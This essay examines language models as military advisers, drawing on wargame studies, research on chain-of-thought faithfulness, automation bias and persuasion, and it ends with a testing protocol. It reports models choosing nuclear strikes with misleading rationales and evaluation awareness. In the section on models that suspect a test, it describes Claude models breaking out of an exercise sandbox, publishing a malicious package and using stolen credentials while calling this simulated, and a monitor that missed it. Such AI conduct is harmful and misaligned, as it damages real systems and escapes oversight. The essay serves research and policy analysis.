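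A rationale can be sound without faithfully reporting why the model made its recommendation. Perhaps the officer's prompt called the crew "hostages", and the model would have recommended talks if the prompt had called them "detainees". The rationale's claims about pressure and talks may all be true, but it leaves out the word that changed the recommendation. A rationale can also be faithful but unsound, as when a model recommends a blockade because it wrongly believes Belmark is an island, and says so. An officer can catch that mistake by checking a map.

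Readers can tell immediately whether an explanation is fluent, but checking whether it is sound takes time and knowledge of the crisis. They can't tell from the text whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, because that depends on what the model would have answered if the prompt had been different.

A clear memo from a human staffer is at least weak evidence that the writer understood the problem, since confused people usually struggle to write clearly. It is much weaker evidence when the writer is a language model, which can produce clear prose about almost anything.

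### What the models wrote

Rivera and colleagues told every model to write up to 250 words of private reasoning before it chose its actions. In one game, GPT-3.5, playing Red, wrote that Purple's new nuclear capabilities threatened Red's security and regional influence. It decided to build up Red's forces, cooperate with two other countries on defence, and carry out a full nuclear attack on Purple to "establish Red's dominance in the region". The nuclear attack comes last in the list and reads as routine, like the other measures. The justification shifts from security to dominance, and the published excerpt includes nothing about how anyone would respond.

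The models gave similar explanations elsewhere in the same experiment. They seemed to equate military spending and deterrence with security, and some used nuclear weapons to try to end a conflict, a tactic strategists call "escalate to de-escalate". GPT-4-Base, the model without RLHF, once justified a nuclear attack by observing that many countries have nuclear weapons and concluding, "We have it! Let's use it." That explanation is unlikely to persuade a commander, but GPT-3.5's memo is more likely to because it uses the vocabulary of real strategy.

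The newer models in Payne's tournament wrote far more sophisticated explanations, about 780,000 words in all. In its game against itself, Claude described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. Its stated reason was that backing down would teach rivals everywhere that pressure works. On the next turn, it wrote "I may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened strategic nuclear strikes.

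Claude made a more extreme move after admitting to a possible bias, although such an admission usually makes an adviser seem more trustworthy. Payne suspects that Claude's confidence in its own analysis encouraged the risk. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly in a game about regime survival. On turn 13 it warned that the existential framing and time pressure could bias its assessments towards the worst case, and on turn 19 it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes.

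Payne's games also let us check whether the models' explanations were sound, because each model had to predict its opponent's next move. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory over GPT-5.2. Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, took this as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking", and predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened strategic strikes and won the game. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but predicted one more threat.

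Claude's forecasts were decent overall. In open-ended games, they missed by an average of 85 points on a ladder that runs up to 1,000. But when Claude underestimated an opponent, the average miss was 172 points, and its explanations could sound just as assured.

### A "controlled" nuclear campaign

A staff officer could easily have written GPT-5.2's explanation for its strikes on turn 19. GPT-5.2 called the campaign "a controlled but decisive matching move", made up of several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". The aim was to force Gemini to halt before the turn 20 deadline "without immediately triggering strategic homeland targeting".

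The word "matching" implies a proportionate response, so a careful reader could ask which of Gemini's moves several nuclear strikes were supposed to match. GPT-5.2 could not see what Gemini was about to do, because both players chose their moves at the same time. On the previous turn, GPT-5.2 had used only conventional force.

"Strictly limited to military targets" describes GPT-5.2's intended targets but leaves out how many civilians live near them and where the fallout would go. The limit also exists only in the attacker's plan, so Gemini would see nuclear explosions on its forces and have to guess whether more were coming.

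The explanation offers no evidence for the claim it depends on most, that the strikes would force a halt. In Payne's tournament, opponents de-escalated after only 18% of moves at the tactical nuclear level or above. That figure was not available to GPT-5.2, and human opponents might react differently from models. Still, a competent adviser would have estimated the chance of success and set out what to do if the strikes failed.

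The word "immediately" also implies that Gemini might attack GPT-5.2's homeland later. A later attack hardly matters in a game that is about to end, but in a real war it could be the plan's worst consequence.

Finally, a campaign is "controlled" only if the forces carry out the order as given and the enemy reacts as expected, and GPT-5.2 could guarantee neither. This was one of the two campaigns that became all-out war through Payne's accident rule, but the word "controlled" would have been unjustified even if the strikes had gone to plan.

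One of Payne's footnotes gives a different account, in which GPT-5.2 deliberately chose all-out war and described it as limited. If that is right, GPT-5.2's explanation was grossly false. But the main text repeatedly gives the milder version, which also fits the wording of the explanation better.

An officer could raise all of these objections without knowing how language models work. But raising them takes time, and a headquarters in a crisis may have little. Reading the explanation also works better for finding faults than for confirming that there are none. An officer can test the claims in the text, but the text contains no sign of an option that the model never generated, such as mediation by a neutral state.

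### Whether the stated reasons produced the choice

Payne describes the models' strategic assessments as direct observations, made as part of the decision process. But Payne directly observed only the text, which may or may not reflect what produced the move. Researchers usually test this by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average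 than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate candour.

Tests that use planted hints may exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions, asking separately whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. By the researchers' measure, this kind of rationalisation occurred in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

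The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible, because a model may seldom contradict itself on plain factual questions and still fail to disclose that a hint swayed it. An officer's prompt is full of possible hints, including the officer's own opinion, and questions about a crisis rarely have an answer that someone can look up. Both studies tested models that are several generations old, so their percentages don't apply to current products.

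An unfaithful explanation can still affect the model's choice. When a model writes its reasoning before choosing, as in the games run by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, that text becomes part of the input for the choice. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English, which suggests the effect can be large. But an explanation can influence a choice and still omit other influences. If Claude explains a launch purely in terms of the military position, the reader won't learn that it might not have launched if it had reasoned in another language.

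The same applies to the order of the options in a menu, which strongly affected Llama's answers on arms control. An officer who read an explanation of a treaty's merits would have no reason to suspect that the order mattered. Asking again with the options reversed would reveal the effect within a minute.

Asking for more detailed explanations helps with some of these problems. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia and was instructed to give two or three sentences of rationale for every decision. These rationales mostly described what a move would achieve and seldom explained why the model had preferred it to the alternatives. Wolfe recommends that future prompts ask which alternatives the model considered and why it rejected them. This would give readers more claims to check, but it would not guarantee faithfulness, because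 a model can write a convincing list of rejected alternatives that played no part in its choice.

### Officers as readers

In the games run by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, no commander read the models' explanations or decided whether to act on them. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who receive advice from models may come to rely on it and carry it out "with minimal deliberation". They cite evidence of over-reliance from other fields but did not test for it in their own experiment.

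Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave a staff more trusting than no introduction at all. However, the participants were members of the public, so the result doesn't show how often trained officers defer to a machine.

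Explanations do not reliably correct this bias. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice, with and without explanations, on tasks such as law-school admission questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The systems were much simpler than today's, and their explanations were less fluent.

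Wolfe's wargame did involve experienced officers. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. ChatGPT invented a legal framework to justify Russia's presence, which was plausible enough that the officers had to debate how to answer it and their public messaging became harder. They also disagreed over whether to keep pressing or hold back after a package of moves that included a complaint to the United Nations and staged video footage.

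These officers knew the text came from an adversary and had every reason to distrust it. The game therefore shows that a fluent fabrication can take up senior officers' time even when they don't believe it. The game did not test how they would have treated the same legal claim in a memo from their own staff's model.

A real case comes closer to that situation. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a language model, according to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026). US forces prepared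 to board the ship, but officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

In *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026), a blog's retelling of the CNN story, Brittiney V writes that the analyst used AI a second time to format the finding as a standard intelligence product. If so, the report looked as though specialists had already vetted it, and readers further up the chain had less reason to question it.

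The case shows that a false claim from a model can lead a military to move forces even when the model recommends nothing. It doesn't show how often this happens, because errors that an officer catches at once, or that nobody catches, never reach the news. Whether boarding the ship would have led to war, as Biddle's headline suggests, depends on how China would have reacted.

### Persuasion by volume

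Automation bias concerns people's trust in machines because they are machines. A model's explanation could also sway a reader by being persuasive, and there is strong evidence for this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again.

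The models shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In a later experiment, a model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

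The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

This matters for decision support because a planning model also supplies more facts and arguments than a busy staff can check. But the researchers had instructed their models to persuade, while a headquarters would normally ask for an assessment. Their participants were discussing public policy and, unlike a commander, would not have to answer for the result. The models' lead over human persuaders was also smaller among better informed participants, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among less informed ones. Officers may be harder still to persuade,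 but a difference of this size is no reason to assume that expertise protects them.

### Accurate advice and human blind spots

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that a model could contribute to a nuclear war without recommending a strike or making a factual error. Their main concern is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. A leader may understand a million deaths as a figure without grasping what it means, while the prospect of saving their own troops is vivid and immediate.

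They support this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a major city that would end it sooner with no further American troop deaths. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6% supported it. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6%, among those told it would kill 2 million.

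When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one, with 2 million deaths, fell to 5.1%. But the share who chose either strike rose to 40%. Most of them chose the smaller one, with 100,000 deaths, apparently because it looked moderate by comparison.

All the casualty figures were explicit, so better information would not have prevented this. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate AI will not by itself make leaders give suffering its proper weight. They expect AI to make the problem worse, because warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can take them in. They call for institutional safeguards to protect leaders from their worst impulses.

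The survey involved no AI and no officers, so extending its findings to military advice still needs testing, but the extension is plausible, particularly when a model drafts the options. If a model gives Arland's minister three responses and one is a massive strike, a smaller strike may look like a sensible middle course. GPT-5.2's explanation invited a similar comparison by describing several nuclear strikes as limited because they spared the enemy's homeland. Comparison could also encourage restraint. Seeing the two strikes together made people in the survey reject the larger one, so a model that always presented a serious diplomatic option alongside drastic ones might have a similar effect.

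A well-argued recommendation is therefore no evidence that following it is safe. The models that produced clear explanations for restraint could produce equally clear ones for a nuclear campaign, and the human studies give little reason to expect that readers can tell good advice from bad by how well it is written.

How often such an explanation would sway a commander is unknown, and the risk depends heavily on it. Suppose a model recommends a drastic step in 1% of consultations. If the commander follows that advice one time in 50, one consultation in 5,000 leads to a drastic step. If the commander follows it half the time, one in 200 does. Simulations can at best help estimate how often the model recommends such a step. How often the commander follows the advice probably also depends on the step. Few commanders would endorse a nuclear strike because a memo was well written, but US forces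 were ready to board a ship because of a false report.

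## Whether the studies are irrelevant or an early indicator

Some readers of the crisis simulations treat the results as an early indicator of how models will behave inside a military staff, and want governments to be cautious now. Others think the games are too artificial, or the faults too easy to fix, to justify restrictions.

The argument for caution has three premises:

- Armed forces use the tested models, or close relatives of them, for work that resembles what the models did in the simulations.
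- The worrying behaviour does not depend only on features peculiar to the games.
- Human review and a more careful set-up will not reliably remove it.

Rivera and colleagues made all three points in 2024, though not in this form. They expected military users to give a model goals and historical background, much as the researchers had done in their own games. They also warned that officials who came to rely on a model might leave it in charge in practice. They concluded that armed forces should hold off on using language models in high-stakes decisions until researchers had studied the models and possible safeguards further. In their policy brief for Stanford HAI, they asked policymakers to be cautious about any proposal to use models in military or foreign-policy decisions.

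In *Why the Military Can’t Trust AI*, an article listed as Stanford CISAC's, team members Max Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider accept using models to write summaries and reports, or to help human planners explore alternative courses of action. They want limits on using models for high-stakes decisions because nobody can fully guarantee what a model will do when given a rare and difficult choice about war. They don't claim that models decide worse than people, and their argument for caution doesn't depend on it.

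Payne shares the concern but adds that his scenarios are artificial and that he ran few games. He expects AI to take a growing part in selecting targets, assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis. He worries most that a model which looks safely restrained in one context may behave very differently in another.

### Which models, and for which jobs

A common objection to these studies is that no government will let a model launch nuclear weapons. Payne agrees but argues in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that the results still matter, partly because models will soon take part in combat decisions at lower levels of conflict.

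The objection refutes any forecast that a chatbot will start a nuclear war by itself, but not a warning about its advice, which reaches the minister whether or not the model can launch anything. It also exposes a weakness in the research, because the best-known results concern nuclear choices, where governments are most determined to keep people in charge. Arland's staff would mostly ask about smaller matters, such as whether to send two more frigates or how to interpret a mobilisation, and the simulations provide much less evidence about those.

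ChatGPT is now on the Pentagon's own platform, so the tested models can no longer be dismissed as ones that would never reach a headquarters. Sceptics could still raise that objection in 2024, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all prohibited military uses. Rivera and colleagues noted those bans and replied that comparable models without such restrictions would probably behave similarly. Elbaum and Panter, who oppose restrictions, point out that companies often build the versions they sell to governments from the public models. A government version may still come with other instructions and documents and extra training, so it may behave differently from the public model.

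A more serious difficulty is that developers soon replace the models that researchers test. OpenAI has already moved from GPT-5.2, the model in Payne's tournament, to GPT-6.2. The studies' precise rates and vendor rankings therefore can't be relied on for current models, because they describe products that a ministry may no longer be able to buy.

Payne offers some evidence that a company's models behave similarly from one generation to the next. In an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, he had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it led to heavy losses, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to the other player. Payne sees the same patterns in the nuclear games. But a resemblance is easy to find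 with only three companies and such loose descriptions, and GPT-5.2 no longer fit its description once it faced a deadline.

Several findings have recurred in different models, which is the better evidence for continuity. Researchers found that answers changed between runs or with the wording of the prompt in the GPT-4 generation, and again in models from 2025 and 2026. The amount of change varies considerably between models, so a future model might be much steadier, but nobody will know until someone tests it. If a ministry dismisses old alarming results because the model has changed, it also has to dismiss old reassuring results.

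### The category error

In their article on AI wargames, Panda and Reddie raise the more basic objection that a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure. Players bring professional habits, half-conscious beliefs and a tolerance for risk shaped by their careers. Much of what analysts learn comes from how the players argued and what they say in the discussion afterwards. States have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so such games are among the few sources of evidence about how leaders might behave in one.

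A game played only by models doesn't provide this evidence. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat such a game as a wargame, because that turns a study of people into a search for the best move. They criticize both those who think the games prove that AI will bring new dangers of escalation and those who hope that models can replace human players and explore strategy cheaply.

The objection succeeds against the second group. Payne himself hopes that models could play thousands of games to test theories of deterrence, but only once researchers know where the models reason like people and where they don't. Without that knowledge, the use of nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games is no evidence that human leaders would use them.

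Panda and Reddie's objection is much weaker against the argument for caution. They grant that games between models produce data about models, and a buyer of decision support needs to know how models behave. They also recommend using models to help human players think through an adversary's likely responses, which is very close to decision support. A model with a distorted picture of how states escalate would pass that distortion on to the players.

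League and Dawson accept that games between models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight, but they disagree with Panda and Reddie about what a wargame may study. Panda and Reddie define a wargame as a method for studying human cognition. League and Dawson would replace "human" with "decision-maker" because they think future decision-makers are likely to be teams of people and AI systems. In their example from *Star Trek*, a wargame about the starship *Enterprise* would fail if it modelled only the captain and left out the bridge crew, one of whom is an android.

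This is a good reply, but it mostly defends research that nobody has done yet. A wargame of a mixed team would have to show both what the model advises and what people do with the advice, and the games by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues had no people in them. The reply establishes that models belong in wargames, but the existing games provide evidence only about the models.

### Behaviour that the game may have caused

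Panda and Reddie also warn against reading too much into results from highly stylised games, and this warning could weaken the argument for caution. The models may have escalated because of the objectives, menus of options and scoring that researchers gave them. League and Dawson's small experiments also suggest this, since nuclear use appeared only after one side received an explicit goal.

The suspicion that wargames themselves cause some escalation is older than language models. Rivera and colleagues cite work by John Emery (2021), who found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery argued that players hold back when a realistic game makes them feel the weight of their decisions, which an abstract game does not. If he is right, some of the escalation in the language model studies comes from the abstraction and would appear whether people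 or models were playing. League and Dawson add that games also encourage human players to act more than they would in reality.

Payne answers one version of this criticism, that the models may simply have been imitating the Cold War, on which he based his two countries. He replies that a recognisable setting lets models use what they have learned about strategy, and that each model played both countries and kept its own style in either role. He also points out that the three models behaved very differently with the same background material, and that a faithful imitation of the Cold War would have ended without nuclear use.

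These are fair points, but they establish less than Payne suggests. They show that the setting did not dictate the result, but not how much it contributed, because every game had the same setting. All three models might have been milder in a dispute between two invented countries with no superpower rivalry.

Rivera and colleagues varied their prompts, for example by removing the countries' histories or objectives. They concluded that these choices can significantly affect how far the models escalate, and admitted that they had not done enough testing without conflicting goals. On this evidence, the escalation rates apply only to the games that produced them. But the same evidence shows that whoever writes the prompt has a large influence on the advice, which matters for a real headquarters because someone there must write the prompts too.

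### Models that suspect a test

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a game. Rivera and colleagues never mentioned a simulation in their prompts, but countries named after colours and a fixed list of 27 actions are strong clues that the scenario is one. A model that recognises a game might escalate because it is playing to win, so the results would overstate the danger. It might instead recognise a safety test and show more restraint than it otherwise would, which would make the results understate the danger.

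Recent models do seem to notice tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). These findings show that the problem is real, but they don't come from crisis simulations, so they don't show how much it affected any nuclear game.

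Evidence that models escalate only because they know they are in a simulation would be reassuring only if they also know when they are not in one. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models apparently did not know this, or did not act on it. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told that they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and they broke into real systems.

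In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then edited the evidence and reran the model from various points in the record. When there were clearer clues that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

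Another model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It eventually corrected this error and stopped its attack, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode.

Anthropic first said that the models had believed their targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that claim as too strong, because the models seem to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue with the task. Researchers who study nuclear games face the same difficulty. A model that writes "this is only a game" before it launches might still have launched in a real war.

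These incidents differ from advising a minister. In the exercises, the models were told to attack computer systems and ran without the safeguards of the released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. An officer in Arland would also not tell the model that the crisis was simulated. But military staffs rehearse constantly, and the file on a real crisis can look much like the file for an exercise, so a model could mistake one for the other even if nobody told it anything false.

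When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This improvement supports the sceptics' point that results go out of date quickly. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was correct this time. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the improvement means for real systems, and calls designing tests that predict real behaviour an open research problem.

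Any rate measured in a simulation is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested, especially if the rate is reassuring. A model that recommends a nuclear strike in a game can at least produce such a recommendation, but one that recommends restraint may do so only because it recognises the game.

### Elbaum and Panter's remedy

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm is excessive because users can correct much of the behaviour themselves. To show this, they partly repeated the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, using only the neutral scenario and one small model, Mistral-7B. They changed either the temperature or the prompt and ran ten games under each condition.

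| Condition | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Instruction to think about planning | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Elbaum and Panter had ChatGPT produce the research summary by condensing a review that the RAND Corporation wrote for military planners. The planning instruction was for the model to write a private note on how to pursue its objectives while reducing the chance of unintended responses. The two instructions and the summary each added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

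Lower temperature also made the games more alike. Individual games scored from about 1 to 12 at temperature 1, and from about 1 to 5 at 0.01. The lowest temperature and the de-escalation instruction each cut posturing, such as military exercises, by more than 40%.

Elbaum and Panter conclude from this that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They regard adoption as inevitable and would prefer research on how to configure the models well. They expect improvements from larger models, access to relevant documents, and extra training on military material. They also point out that escalation is sometimes the right policy, which the alarming studies tend to neglect. In their view, the aim should be advice that fits the user's needs.

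The experiment does refute the idea that models escalate no matter what anyone does. It doesn't establish the broader conclusion, partly because it tested only one model. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge this but consider Mistral-7B a hard test, since it should escalate more than the others. It apparently didn't, because its average score without any remedy was well below those of GPT-4 (9.8) and GPT-3.5 (20.9) in the neutral games run by Rivera and colleagues. The two set-ups may differ in ways that affect the scores, but the comparison doesn't support the claim that the test was especially hard.

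Considerable escalation also remained with either remedy. On the last day of the game, the average score was 11.1 without a remedy, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction. Even 6.5 is slightly above the average without a remedy over all 14 days. The game was too short to show whether a month-long crisis would have erased much of the benefit or the scores would have levelled off.

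The success of the de-escalation instruction is evidence that the model is sensitive to wording. The drop is partly a reasonable response to the request, since a competent adviser would also respond when asked to consider de-escalation. But the planning instruction asked the model to reduce the risk of unwanted responses, in a sentence of almost the same form, and produced only half the drop. The summary of research on escalation produced almost none. With ten games per condition, chance may account for part of these gaps. If the gaps are real, an officer would have had trouble guessing in advance which 50 words would work.

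If one instruction can make a model milder, another could make it harsher, perhaps by accident. Instructions also don't always work. When Lamparth and colleagues described their simulated officials as strict pacifists, the choices hardly changed. The temperature remedy isn't always available, because several current products no longer let users change the setting.

A lower score does not necessarily mean better advice, because the scale gives talks a low score even if Belmark uses the time to occupy the strait. Elbaum and Panter's results are therefore a strong reason to configure a model carefully and test that exact configuration, but a weak reason to assume that careful configuration has solved the problem.

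### Whether people will catch the errors

Military users may still reject bad advice. Evidence that people sometimes rely too much on machines makes this less certain, and Schneider thinks human overconfidence is the main danger of military AI. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, she supports this with her own wargame about cyberattacks. The players were close to nuclear war with no good way out, and had a new cyber weapon that could disrupt the enemy's control of its nuclear forces. They were told that nobody knew how well the weapon would work or for how long. Many ignored the uncertainty because they wanted a solution. Those who knew little about nuclear strategy were more inclined to use the weapon and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal.

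Schneider expects something similar with AI, particularly among young soldiers and newly elected leaders. The inference is reasonable, though a cyber weapon differs from a written recommendation. Her players also had reason to believe in the weapon because they had run out of alternatives. A minister who likes none of the available options may be in the same position when a model offers a new one.

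An army could reduce the danger by training staffs and tracking how they use the advice. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon is trying to keep its users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affects them. A former senior official suggested that the urgency of deployment may be the reason. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, predicts that people will be unable to supervise everything military AI does and will have to trust it. That prediction is most convincing for drone swarms, which may leave no time for human decisions. But Arland's dispute over a supply ship would unfold over days, giving its minister time to question a proposed blockade.

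Anthropic tested whether other AI systems could catch this behaviour by running them on the records of its incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught it reliably. But one that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A second model that checks a military recommendation by reading its rationale could make the same mistake.

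An earlier article in War on the Rocks argues that a purely risk-based view of these tools tends to miss the social context in which people develop and use them. This is true, and it applies to optimists as well. The same model would be much more dangerous with a staff that forwards its drafts unread than with one that argues over every draft. Simulations without people can't show which kind of staff is more common. Human review will probably stop most recommendations for a nuclear strike but is less likely to catch an omission from a summary.

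### How much caution follows

Even if all three premises hold, caution follows only if a mistake would do more harm than a delay. Carnegie Council's *Risking Escalation for the Sake of Efficiency* (2024) relies on this comparison when it describes conflict as a field where one misstep could have dire global consequences. But delay does harm too. CNAS wants the United States to adopt AI faster while keeping it under human control, and Schneider warns that a military that trusts nothing its AI tools produce will be unable to respond. Caution is therefore easiest to justify when it sacrifices little, as with testing a tool before buying it, and hardest when it means giving up a useful tool altogether.

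It also matters which findings the caution rests on. The headline rates are a poor basis, because nearly every objection damages them.

The findings about variance and sensitivity hold up much better, partly because the sceptics' own arguments support them. A sceptic who says that a model escalated only because it was given a certain objective or deadline, or because it detected that it was in a game, accepts that such features can control what the model recommends. Elbaum and Panter say so openly when they write that models are only as good as their users' configurations and prompts. It is equally hard to blame the game for differences between repeated runs, since the game was the same each time. To dismiss these findings, a sceptic would have to show that the model becomes steady outside the laboratory, and no study has shown that.

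This supports requiring armed forces to test a model in the form they will use, and perhaps requiring vendors to provide a safety case. It doesn't support a general ban, since Lamparth and Schneider accept models for summaries and for exploring options. They may even be too relaxed about summaries, since the false report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship contained no recommendations.

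## Testing a model before the military buys it

Crisis simulations give Arland's defence ministry a good reason to test a model before buying it, but they can't show how the model will behave in the ministry's own headquarters. A model's advice depends on its version, its standing instructions, the wording of the question and chance. Published results usually come from other versions with other instructions, so only a test of the product as the staff will use it can show how it will behave.

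If advice changes this easily, the ministry's own results may not hold in the next crisis either. No test removes that difficulty, because nobody knows what the next crisis will be. But testing the real model with its real instructions and documents removes several other differences between the test and actual use. Even if the results don't forecast the model's advice, the ministry can use them to find a recommendation that rules the product out, compare two products under the same conditions, or learn which details of a prompt change the advice. It can also compare them with results from the next version.

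Jensen and colleagues ran their benchmark on models without any customer's instructions, documents or tools, and they write that any system with its own set-up needs a separate, independent evaluation.

### The steps of a test

The findings from the simulations suggest the steps below. The benchmark's recommendations include some of them, and its suggestions for future research include others.

| Step | Place in the benchmark's recommendations |
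|---|---|
| Pinned version with its real instructions and documents | Future research |
| Repeated runs | Recommended |
| Shuffled options | Recommended |
| Varied acting states | Recommended |
| Varied deadlines and objectives | Not mentioned, though Scale AI's list includes framing and context |
| Free-text answers | Partly recommended, as a "None of the above" option |
| Results for each scenario | Recommended in Scale AI's list |
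| Officers working with the model | Future research |
| Retesting after each update | Not mentioned |

A pinned version is a model frozen so that the vendor cannot change it during testing or use. The ministry should also freeze the standing instructions, searchable documents and adjustable settings, because changing any of them can change the advice. The test documents should be as messy as Arland's own. A real file on the detained ship might hold forty reports, several contradictory, whereas most simulations supply a tidy summary.

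League and Dawson see two ways to keep a vendor's updates from disrupting a study. Researchers can work closely with the vendor, or they can store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, on their own computers. Local storage also makes it easier to use classified scenarios, but researchers can't store the most advanced commercial models this way. A ministry that tests a local model and then buys a commercial one hasn't tested the model it will use.

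The scenarios should match the staff's work. Elbaum and Panter's example of an officer who wants deterrent options after a troop movement is a better guide than a president deciding on a nuclear strike. Arland might test a model on whether to send two more frigates, how to interpret a mobilisation and how to condense forty reports into a page. For the benchmark, one expert wrote each scenario and two other people checked it. Military officers on research fellowships then reviewed a sample and judged all of it valid.

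Testers ask the model each question several times, in a new session each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. If the question is multiple choice, they shuffle the options and count how often the model picks each one, regardless of its position. They should also keep the order fixed in some runs, to separate the effect of the order from random variation.

Next, testers change one feature of a scenario at a time. Varying the acting state matters most if the staff will ask the model to play an adversary. Testers should also vary deadlines and objectives, because GPT-5.2's escalation in Payne's games and the nuclear use in League and Dawson's games seemed to depend on them. For Arland, they might add that the minister wants an answer by noon, or replace "free the crew" with "free the crew on our terms". They should write down beforehand which changes ought to alter the advice,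 since otherwise almost any result can look reasonable afterwards. When an irrelevant change alters the advice, they can check whether the model's rationale mentions it.

Answers chosen from a fixed menu are easy to count, but military staff will mostly ask a model for written advice. Jensen and colleagues checked what their menus left out by rerunning a sample of prompts with a "None of the above" option, which let the model propose something else. The models used it in 19% of escalation responses and 39% of the others. All 14 "None of the above" responses on arms control proposed conditional cooperation, which the original two-option menu had not allowed.

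Most of the alternatives were close to a listed option with conditions added. Two reviewers compared the 40 alternatives with each model's usual answer to the same prompt, and at least one reviewer found a match in 28 cases. A menu therefore captures the general direction of a model's advice fairly well but loses the conditions. Those matter to a commander, because "blockade the port" and "blockade the port if the crew is still in custody on Friday" are different orders. Officers should also read and sort a set of free-text answers without knowing which model wrote them.

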